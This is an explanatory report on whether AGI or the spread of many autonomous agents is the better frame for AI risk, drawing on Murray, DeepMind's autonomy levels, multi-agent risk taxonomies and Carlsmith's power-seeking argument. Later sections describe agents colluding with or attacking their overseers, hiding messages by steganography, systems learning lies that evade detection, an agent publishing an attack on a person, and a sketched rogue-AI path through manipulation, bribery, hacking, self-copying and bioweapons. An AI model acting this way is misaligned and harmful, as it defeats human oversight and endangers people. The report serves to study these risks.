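# Is AGI the right question for AI risk, or the spread of autonomous agents whose preferences are hard to know?

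## What the dispute is about and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Much of the debate about catastrophic risk from AI concerns when such a system will arrive. Some critics think this is the wrong question and that the danger lies in AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to take actions rather than only answer questions. In the critics' view, the risk depends on how many agents are at work, how freely they act and how little anyone knows about what they pursue.

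Malcolm Murray, a researcher on AI risk assessment, argued in a July 2024 column for the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily that the question of AGI and its arrival is "a red herring and the wrong question" because there is no one type of general intelligence. He wrote that people should instead ask when the world will contain "a plethora of agentic intelligences" acting on preferences "that may be largely unknown or incomprehensible to us". *The risks of proliferating AI agents* (2024), a July 22 post on the blog New Savanna, reproduces the central passage.

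### Murray's reasoning

Murray divides a risk scenario into a hazard, the actors involved, their incentives, the controls that stand in the way, and the harms that follow. In bank fraud, for example, the hazard is a language model that writes convincing messages, the actors are criminals, the incentive is money, the controls are spam filters and the bank's own checks, and the harm is somebody's lost savings. An analyst who can identify every part can estimate how often the scenario will occur and which control most needs strengthening.

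That method still worked for the AI of 2024. Murray's expert study had found that AI increased the quantity of harmful events more than their quality. In the fraud example, this means more fraudulent messages but no new kind of crime, so the analyst has to revise the numbers but can keep the structure. Murray added that AI models were already far better than people at playing games, producing images and optical recognition, yet the world was still "recognizable and analyzable". He attributed this to the models not being agentic.

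Agents are different because they enter the scenario as actors. An analyst knows roughly what a fraudster wants, but if the actor is software whose preferences nobody knows, the analyst can't describe its incentives, and it becomes hard to say which controls will hold. Adding more agents makes this worse, since each may react to the others. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a thousand form 499,500, not counting larger groups. Murray concluded that the unknown variables could become too many for anyone to trace a risk from its source to its harm, so he wanted society to work on resilience.

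This argument has a gap, because the systems Murray cited were narrow as well as passive. A program that plays games takes no action in the wider world, but it also can't do much besides play games. The fact that the world stayed analysable therefore fits two explanations equally well: Murray's, that the models were not agents, and the rival one, that they were not general. Separating the two would require a broad system that only answers questions, or a narrow one that acts a great deal.

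### Four claims in one column

The passage makes four claims: AGI is ill-defined; autonomy, or how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps, matters more for risk than breadth of ability; the number of agents matters; and their preferences are hard to know. These claims are compatible, but a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

Many people think AGI is ill-defined without drawing any conclusion about agents. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is specialised and that there is no agreed meaning of AGI in industry or academia. They would replace AGI with another capability target, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Their objection would hold even if no AI system ever acted on its own. The writer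 Robin Sloan, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, also wants to move on to "new questions", but because he finds the idea of generality clear enough and thinks that language models have already achieved it.

The claim about autonomy does not depend on rejecting the term AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, keeps the term, defines it, and rates autonomy on a separate scale. It lists misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, as an example risk only at the fully autonomous end of that scale. It also treats capability as a prerequisite for risk, so it does not go as far as Murray, but a reader could adopt the whole framework and still conclude that autonomy deserves more attention than breadth. The claim also does not require many agents, since a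 single agent with control of a power grid would be enough.

Having many agents can cause problems even when every agent's aims are known and ordinary. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists coordination failures, harmful competition and collusion among the problems that can arise when many agents and people interact. For example, trading programs that all openly seek profit can still sell into the same falling market. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes going on a hike while several research agents he had started beforehand read thousands of papers and assembled reports for him. These agents worked autonomously toward goals Clark chose, but their number does not show whether they would have pursued anything else along the way.

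Someone can believe that AI systems' preferences are opaque and still keep AGI at the centre. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects the emergent behaviours of AI to become "increasingly difficult to predict", and also restates OpenAI's mission as making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Behaviour that is hard to predict is close to, but not quite the same as, preferences that nobody knows. A single very capable system with unknown preferences is an old worry about AGI, and it doesn't depend on there being many agents.

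Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. For example, an incident in which hundreds of agents did damage would support the claim about numbers but would not change the definition of AGI.

### Three meanings of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Because this definition includes autonomy, it complicates Murray's contrast. If AGI in this sense arrives, highly capable autonomous agents will have arrived too, so the two questions overlap. They still differ, because agents could spread widely while far from able to do most paid work. Morris and colleagues object that economic value leaves out some of what people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional skill, and that the definition seems to require putting a system to work before anyone can call it AGI.

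Morris and colleagues' own framework separates capability from autonomy, which OpenAI's definition combines. They rate a system's performance on a task against people who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. They also classify the system as narrow or general. A general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think this level comes closest to many earlier conceptions of AGI. Autonomy doesn't affect the rating, and they note that developers may build an AGI and choose not to let it act by itself.

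In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, which helps a little with the gap in Murray's argument. The chatbots of that year handled a broad range of tasks and mostly just answered prompts, and risk analysis still worked after they arrived. They are better evidence for his explanation than the game-playing programs are, but still mild evidence, because on this rating they fell short of a typical skilled adult at most tasks.

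Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence in a machine, because engineers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had) and the difficulty of generalising from that practice to new situations. In his formal model, a learning system trains on a task and produces a "skill program", which is then frozen and tested on situations it has not met. The program's score measures skill, while intelligence is a property of the system that produced the program. If two systems have the same priors and the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

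Chollet does not present this as the "one true" definition. He says he does not model why a learning system should pursue the goal of producing good programs, so his account covers neither autonomy nor preferences.

These definitions differ enough to classify the same system differently. Suppose a system could answer any question as well as a skilled professional and learn new tasks, but only after enormous amounts of practice, and never acted unprompted. OpenAI's definition would exclude it because it lacks autonomy. Morris and colleagues could plausibly call it a Competent AGI. Chollet would credit it with a lot of skill but little intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample of other definitions, which vary even more. One requires a system to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore means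 little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

Researchers are still refining definitions of AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues recognise only two degrees of generality, and propose five instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the DeepMind levels with a taxonomy of human cognition. It argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and compare machines with people too loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

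### Agents, autonomy and preferences

Computer scientists used the term "agent" long before the current products appeared, and they used it more loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition includes anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would cover a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions and find four recurring properties, each a matter of degree: autonomy, efficacy (how much effect a system has on its environment), complexity of goals, and generality. On their account, generality is one property of an agent among several, so "AGI or agents?" is a choice between dimensions that a single system can combine.

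*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most usable scale for autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, the paper compares them using the same model, tools and request, in which a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

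| Level | Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user does or can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share in parallel | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, returning for advice and preferences | Comments, asks for changes and pauses the agent, but cannot take over |
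| 4 | Approver | Chooses sources, data and the format of the report | Supplies passwords and approves or rejects consequential steps |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with analysis and figures | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. Morris and colleagues agree that people choose it, but add that rising capability "unlocks" the higher levels, because few users will leave a weak system alone with an important task. The dispute over AGI depends partly on which of these points matters more. If developers can set autonomy freely at any level of capability, the spread of autonomous agents is a separate question from AGI. But if rising capability is mostly what leads to more autonomy, asking about AGI is already an indirect way of asking about agents.

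A system's capability and its autonomy can differ widely. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human, and Morris and colleagues place it at the Superhuman level among narrow systems. When a player enters a position for analysis, Stockfish returns its best moves and stops, so in that use it has no autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse case, an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs continuously in the background of an application and does large volumes of sums unsupervised. This agent is highly autonomous but has trivial abilities. It also poses very little threat, so anyone who ranks autonomy above breadth must mean autonomy combined with some real power to affect the world.

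Feng and colleagues allow the user in their scale to be another AI agent. An agent may therefore wait for approval at every step and still act without human oversight, if the approver is also an AI agent. In a dispute about catastrophic risk, the relevant kind of autonomy is freedom from direction or approval by a person, and a low level on the scale does not guarantee that a person is directing or approving what the agent does.

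In this report, a system's preferences are what its choices tend to bring about across situations. The chess engine Stockfish prefers winning positions in this sense. The word doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same point about agency when they note that a robot can cross a room and carry out complex tasks in it without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

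Murray's phrase "unknown or incomprehensible" covers two different problems. Unknown preferences are ones that researchers have not yet established but might establish with better tests. Incomprehensible preferences are ones that people could not understand even after every test, because no description of them would make sense in human terms, and this problem may have no remedy. Both problems are distinct from misalignment. An agent with unknown preferences may pursue exactly what its developers intended, but they cannot tell whether it does.

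## The case that many autonomous agents are the danger

Murray's column was too short to explain everything he asserted in it. Other writers have explained why it is dangerous to hand control to software, and why a thousand agents could be worse than one. They start from the observation that people give software more freedom because this saves them work, and that each time they do, they lose some of their ability to foresee what the software will do and to stop it. Their argument does not depend on any system being superhuman or malicious.

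### What makes a system more of an agent

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, draw no line between agents and other software. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
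- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks out related works, reads them, looks through their bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The user no longer has to say which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to. By skipping these steps, the user also loses chances to notice a mistake.

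Chan and colleagues argue that autonomy alone does not make a system an agent. They consider many factory robots autonomous, since these run for long periods without an operator, but not agents, since their actions affect only the product they are making.

Chan and colleagues wrote partly to counter the view that designers fully control what their software does. The designer of a machine-learning system supplies an objective and a learning procedure, and the system learns how to meet the objective. They cite move 37 from the match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move seemed confusing, and they take it as evidence that a system with more freedom may find better solutions than people could. This freedom is one reason companies want such systems, and it also makes the systems' behavior hard to anticipate.

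Agents can cause harm without malfunctioning. A recommendation system that learns over long periods how to keep people engaged has an incentive to change what they want, if that raises its score. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, though no single rent it recommended would have looked like an emergency.

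These cases bear on the gap in Murray's argument because they involve narrow systems that act a great deal. If the systems did cause the harm, then autonomous systems can do damage without having broad abilities. But the evidence is uncertain, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that studies of social media have found conflicting results. Higher rents are also far less serious than a catastrophe, and people could trace them to a suspected cause, which Murray expects to become impossible.

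Chan and colleagues expected AI systems' agency to keep increasing because it saves companies labour and brings researchers prestige, armed forces fear falling behind their rivals, and regulators had done little to prevent it. Their final reason, which supports the case for focusing on AGI, is that agency may emerge from improvements in general capability even when nobody designs it in. For example, larger language models turned out to be able to reason step by step, which is useful for long tasks.

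### Agents that nobody is watching

Jonathan Zittrain, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worries about "set it and forget it" software, which its owner starts and then leaves unattended. He made the case in a 2024 essay for The Atlantic, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, and explained it in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an episode of the Lawfare podcast. His oldest example is the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself across the early internet much further than its creator intended. Experts ran most of the machines on that small network, so they could remove it, whereas most owners of today's machines are not experts.

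Another of his examples involves two booksellers on Amazon. Michael Eisen noticed a used book on sale there for about $2.4 million, and a second copy for somewhat less. He inferred that each seller had left a pricing rule running. One kept its price 1% below its competitor's. The other, which probably didn't own the book, charged about 30% more than the first and would have bought the first seller's copy to fill any order. Each round of adjustments multiplied the price by about 1.29 (0.99 × 1.30). At one round a day, a $20 book passes $2.4 million in under seven weeks. Both rules made commercial sense, and neither involved machine learning.

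Zittrain concludes that an agent can go wrong by choosing harmful means to a goal its owner stated loosely. It can also go wrong while behaving sensibly, as the pricing rules did, because its designer assumed there would be no other programs like it.

He thinks of agency as a set of dials. One dial is how much an owner can leave to the system after giving it a general goal. Another is how far the system can act outside its sandbox, such as a chat window where it can only return text. He was struck by how casually developers had crossed that boundary when they connected ChatGPT to services that let it place orders. Asking users to confirm each action helps less than one might hope, because they see so many requests that they approve them without thinking.

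Zittrain also doubts that anyone has the job of applying the lessons of past failures. When agents act between firms or marketplaces, no single firm has to bear the risk. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a small case in which an anonymous operator set up an agent to contribute to open-source scientific software, and the agent published an attack on the blog's author. The operator kept it running for six more days without explaining why. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company had a full picture of what the agent was doing.

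*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes how this problem grows. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. When several organisations deploy agents into a shared marketplace under agreed rules, no single organisation can do this. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and an organisation may not know who is behind the agents its own agents deal with.

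### Ceding control in steps

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of program, each giving the system more control than the last. In a simple processor, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. In a router, the model picks between paths that people have written. With tool calls, people decide which functions the program performs, and the model decides how to carry them out. A multi-step agent decides which functions to run, when and how, so people control only which functions exist. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, which leaves the system in control.

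Mitchell and colleagues think risk rises with autonomy because a model's mistakes can have wider effects. In a simple processor, a mistake may only put a wrong sentence on a screen. In a system that calls tools, it can lead to the wrong tool being used. A multi-step agent bases later steps on the mistake, and with a fully autonomous agent there is no fixed limit to where it leads. They worry most about threats to human life, and about systems whose freedom to write and run code lets them override human control.

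They based this analysis on research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They did not measure accident rates, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on reasoning about what could go wrong at each level. Some benefits rise too, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful. They therefore favour semi-autonomous systems and oppose only those that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Their objection does not cover a coding agent that runs its own programs within limits people set.

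This last level is also hard to separate from generality, because a system that can write and run any program it needs can attempt almost any task on a computer. In the middle of the scale, a system may have broad permission to act but ordinary abilities, so the argument from autonomy is most distinct there from the argument about AGI.

### What numbers add

All of this applies to a single agent. One effect of having many is that people cannot pay attention to them all. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that beyond this no person or group could keep track of what the agents are doing. This figure is his judgement, not a measurement, but its exact value hardly matters because the actual numbers of agents are so much larger. He notes that OpenAI recently set about 10,000 agents to work on a mathematics problem.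 According to Krebs on Security (2026), Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week, but they had posted only somewhat more than 100,000 messages. This suggests that most had posted nothing, so registrations are a poor guide to how many agents are active.

Interaction between agents is the larger worry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. For example, two self-driving cars may both try to avoid a collision but follow incompatible rules about which gives way. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two hospitals' purchasing agents bid up the price of a scarce drug until neither hospital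 can afford it. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when pricing programs settle on high prices that no seller asked for.

The purchasing agents in this example both do what their owners want. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own person or organisation can't prevent conflict if the interests of those people or organisations diverge. This is a reason to doubt that safety research can deal with one system at a time. An error that is tolerable in one agent may also compound as other agents act on it, and a group may acquire capabilities or goals that none of its members has. If the group's combined capability were general, the group would be a patchwork AGI.

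Hammond and colleagues identify seven factors that make such failures more likely, including private information, feedback loops, and difficulty in making credible commitments. They acknowledged in early 2025 that systems of many advanced agents were still rare, or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses, so their taxonomy mostly described what could go wrong.

### Cascades

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which a minor bug disrupts a major internet provider in July 2028. Its customers' agents start renting servers from other cloud companies. Agents at those companies mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Other businesses switch to servers on their own premises, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts.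 Millions of self-driving vehicles pull over and trap ambulances in traffic. Meanwhile, retail investors' trading agents chase market swings until the only remedy is to shut every market. Hundreds of people die, although each agent has done what its owner set it up to do.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces this kind of reasoning to Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argued that systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled are prone to catastrophe, because small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work as intended. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can step in. Agents plausibly tighten the coupling, since they react faster than the people they replace.

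Any one long chain of events is unlikely to be completed, however. If a cascade needs five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, only about 3% of initial failures will lead to the full cascade. The reply is that a world full of agents offers many possible chains. The closest real precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading disrupted financial markets. Zittrain describes the investigations into its causes as somewhat equivocal. The crash also stayed within finance, whereas the 2028 scenario requires failures to spread between industries.

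Cascades support Murray's claim about the number of agents but not his claim about their preferences, because every agent in the scenario has a purpose that its owner could state in a sentence.

### Selection against restraint

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) connect the number of agents with their preferences through a story about a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, but the ten that carry on return with a full catch, which raises the question of how many will turn back next time. They expect AI agents to face the same situation without the norms, reputations and laws that give people some reason for restraint. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning the agents one at a time.

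This can happen without any agent changing its behaviour, because owners can replace one agent with another. Suppose that a tenth of all agents ignore inconvenient rules, and that their numbers grow 20% faster each month than those of the rest. They will be in the majority after about thirteen months. The preferences common in the population will then reflect what competition rewarded, whatever the developers intended. This adds to the trouble researchers already have inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour in tests.

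The conclusion depends on rule-breaking being profitable. If an agent gets its owner sued or drives away customers, the owner has a reason to choose a more careful one, and selection would then favour restraint. Bariach and Law offer a parable and an argument but no data from a real market in agents, so the direction of selection remains open. They still call training safe agents "essential", and ask for equally serious work on the conditions in which agents interact.

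### One thousand agents

A made-up example shows why it matters whether agents fail separately or together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance per day of seriously departing from its instructions. In one version, the failures are independent. In the other, all the agents share a flaw, and on 0.1% of days something triggers it in every one of them.

| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
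|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure on a given day | about 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a whole year without any failure | practically zero | about 69% |

The chance that all 1,000 agents behave on a given day is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one fails. Both versions have the same expected number of failures, but whether they are equally dangerous depends on what the agents do. If each failure costs $100 regardless of the others, the company should be indifferent between them. If the agents run hospital pharmacies, the system can cope with one failure a day but may collapse when every pharmacy fails at once.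 An analyst who reported only the expected number of failures would rate the two versions equally dangerous in both cases.

Experience is also a less reliable guide when the agents share a trigger for failure. The company sees about 365 failures in the first year if they are independent, and can study them. It will probably see none if the agents share a trigger, and may give them more freedom as a result.

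This arithmetic leaves out failures that arise only when agents interact. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. Testing 1,000 agents one at a time would leave all 499,500 pairs untested. At one minute per pair, testing every pair would take 347 days and still wouldn't cover larger groups.

### Whether many agents are really many

One objection is that most agents are copies of a few models. Hammond and colleagues themselves note that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. A thousand copies of one model might be closer to a single system acting in a thousand places at once, much like the powerful single AI of the older debate about AGI. An attack by about 1,200 OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face prompted CBS News to publish *What is an "AI swarm,"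 and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* In the article, the safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm to a bee colony, which may be "better viewed as having one single mind".

Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, make a similar point about people who manipulate opinion online. A crowd can be wise only if its members are distinct individuals, and they are not when one operator speaks through thousands of invented personas. An observer who counted the personas could learn how far the operator can reach, but not how many independent judgements are involved.

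The objection shows that a headcount is a bad measure of risk, but it doesn't show that a population of copies is safe. The results in the right-hand column of the table come from copies. Real populations are probably somewhere between identical copies and fully independent agents. If the 1,000 agents ran on ten models, with 100 copies of each and a separate trigger for each model, the average would still be one failure a day, but agents would fail on only about 1% of days, usually 100 at a time.

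But it weakens the point about untested pairs. Ten models form only 55 combinations, counting each model paired with itself, and a company could test them all in an afternoon. Differences in instructions, memory and tools would add many more, since two copies of a model can behave differently when they have different jobs. Still, advocates of this position can't argue that both risks are at their highest in the same population. As agents become more alike, a shared flaw is more likely to make many of them fail together, but unforeseen interactions become less likely because there are fewer kinds to test.

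### Whether agents can check one another

A more hopeful objection is that many agents can also supervise one another. One agent can review another's actions before they take effect, and agents that serve different people can limit each other's power. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to help ordinary users compare contract terms, challenge unfair charges and coordinate complaints against large platforms. They accept that systems of many agents may also bring collusion and cascading failure, but think good governance could secure the benefits. On this view, a world with few agents might be worse if powerful companies owned them all.

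Supervision can greatly reduce the number of serious departures that get through if reviewers and agents fail independently. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a reviewer that misses one serious departure in ten. The average number that get through then falls from one a day to one every ten days, and a second reviewer with different blind spots would reduce it to one every hundred days. But if the reviewers are copies of the same model as the agents and share its trigger, they fail on the same day as the agents, and the company gains nothing from them when it most needs them.

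Reviewers may also cooperate with the agents they are supposed to check. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a threat to safety schemes that set one AI system against another, and describe a case study in which agents attacked their overseers without any prompting. Agents could hide messages to each other inside ordinary text (steganography), so a person reading the exchange might see nothing wrong. Using different models as reviewers would make a shared flaw less likely, but it wouldn't rule out collusion.

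*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that rely less on the reviewers' good behaviour. Commitment devices would enforce agreements between agents, incident reporting would let people or other agents report problems, and rollbacks would help to void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback might have cancelled an order for a $2.4 million book, but it would come too late for a patient in an ambulance stuck in traffic. These tools also need someone who can operate them and make others use them. A company can impose them on its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that the open internet has no central authority to do so.

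## The case that general capability is the danger

Rollbacks and incident reports assume that people can still correct an agent after it has gone wrong. The case for keeping AGI, or a threshold like it, at the centre concerns systems for which this would no longer be true. Its supporters can agree that agents are spreading, that nobody watches most of them, and that some of the resulting accidents will kill people. They part from Murray over the worst outcome, one that people can never undo. Their argument has four steps:

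1. People can usually notice and repair the errors of agents with limited abilities.
2. A catastrophe becomes irreversible only if something defeats their attempts at repair.
3. Defeating those attempts takes many different skills at once.
4. The breadth and level of an AI system's abilities therefore decide whether the worst outcome is possible.

### Errors that people can repair

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He compares AI with nuclear accidents, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. An AI system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. A system that doesn't seek power may still do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people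 take that power away. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain a system that doesn't seek power in time.

Hundreds of people die in the fictional blackout of July 2028, but no agent opposes the officials who shut the markets. By Carlsmith's reasoning, society would recover from this disaster.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reason similarly about mistakes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. They define a mistake as an AI system causing harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. They use "misalignment" only for harm that a system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misalignment or deliberate misuse does, because ordinary safety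 engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, works well when there is no adversary.

This confidence does not extend to the cascade. Shah and colleagues classify harms that arise between many people, organisations and AI systems separately, as "structural risks", and leave them out of the plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply alone. That division of labour is sensible, but it is not evidence that the harms would stay small.

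Some damage is also irreversible even if the system that caused it doesn't resist correction. An agent that runs a laboratory could release a lethal virus by mistake, and the virus would spread by itself. Supporters of the threshold can answer that the danger then lies in the virus and in who has access to it, since a careless technician could do the same. This is fair, but supporters who say it concede that a limited agent in the wrong place could cause a catastrophe. People can usually, but not always, repair such agents' errors.

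AI systems also become harder to correct as they become more capable. Carlsmith contrasts a system that a laboratory catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts down with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He calls early, containable misbehaviour a "warning shot" and thinks it should worry people a great deal, but he doubts that such warnings will be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they wouldn't detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remains. If he is right, a long record of correcting limited agents is weak evidence of how capable ones will behave.

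### Five skills at once

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a rough sketch of how a rogue AI could defeat human correction, though they think nobody can predict the exact course of events, just as nobody can predict the moves by which a chess program will beat them. The system would plan carefully and acquire resources and skills, then gain influence by manipulating public opinion, bribing people and hacking, and finally disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. A program that only predicts protein structures can do almost none of this, even if it predicts them better than any biologist. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider narrow systems unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

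Suppose, for illustration, that taking control requires planning, hacking, persuasion, concealment and biological engineering, and that an AI system has a 0.9 chance of being good enough at each. If these chances are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If its chance of being good enough at persuasion were only 0.1 and the other four chances stayed at 0.9, the combined chance would fall to about 0.07.

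The calculation assumes that the skills are independent, that nobody helps the system, and that nothing can substitute for a missing skill. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | All five skills at 0.9 | Persuasion at 0.1, the rest at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills are independent, with no help and no substitutes | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Skills are linked as closely as possible | 0.90 | 0.10 |
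| An even chance of finding a person to do the persuading if the system can't | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Another plan needs no persuasion | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The assumption that skills are independent matters least for the system that is weak at persuasion. Skills probably rise together, since Bengio and colleagues note that learning systems benefit greatly from exposure to many different tasks. Linking them makes a system that is strong in everything much more dangerous, because its chance of success rises from 0.59 to 0.90. But a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest necessary part, so weak persuasion still limits the danger to people.

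Human help weakens the argument more. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a rogue system could pay individuals or companies to complete tasks, or offer a dictator technological advantages in return for cooperation. In the table, an even chance of finding a helper raises the weaker system's chance of success from 0.07 to 0.36. The helper could also be another AI system. Five specialists, each with a 0.9 chance in its own field, would reach the same 0.59 as the single generalist if they cooperated perfectly. Bengio and colleagues warn about collusion between narrow agents with complementary skills.

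A system's lack of one skill gives no protection if it can follow another plan that doesn't need that skill. Carlsmith considers specialised systems much less dangerous than general ones, but gives examples of how they could still be very dangerous. A system good at hacking and copying itself could spread widely, and one skilled in science could design a new virus.

The number of agents also matters, even if the threshold argument is otherwise right, because more agents can make more attempts. If ten independent attempts each had a 0.07 chance of success, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from the failures. The arithmetic supports the conclusion that a missing skill protects people for as long as nobody supplies it and no plan works without it, which is weaker than "no AGI, no catastrophe".

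### Whether capability is dangerous without agency

None of these writers thinks that broad ability is enough by itself. Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
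- Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith argues that a system with all three properties and problematic objectives would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, an estimate he called "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

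He says his conditions do not require AGI, superintelligence or human-level AI. It would be enough for a system to excel at a few powerful tasks, and several smaller systems could do this together. The most detailed argument for existential risk from misaligned AI therefore does not depend on AGI being a coherent idea, which makes Murray's complaint about the term much weaker. Murray also gets some of what he wanted, because two of the three conditions concern how a system plans rather than how well it performs.

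Agentic planning isn't quite the same as autonomy. Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agentic planner if it chooses its answers to promote an objective. Murray attributed the calm of 2024 to AI models not being agentic. By Carlsmith's standard, a chatbot's lack of tools isn't enough to show that it isn't agentic.

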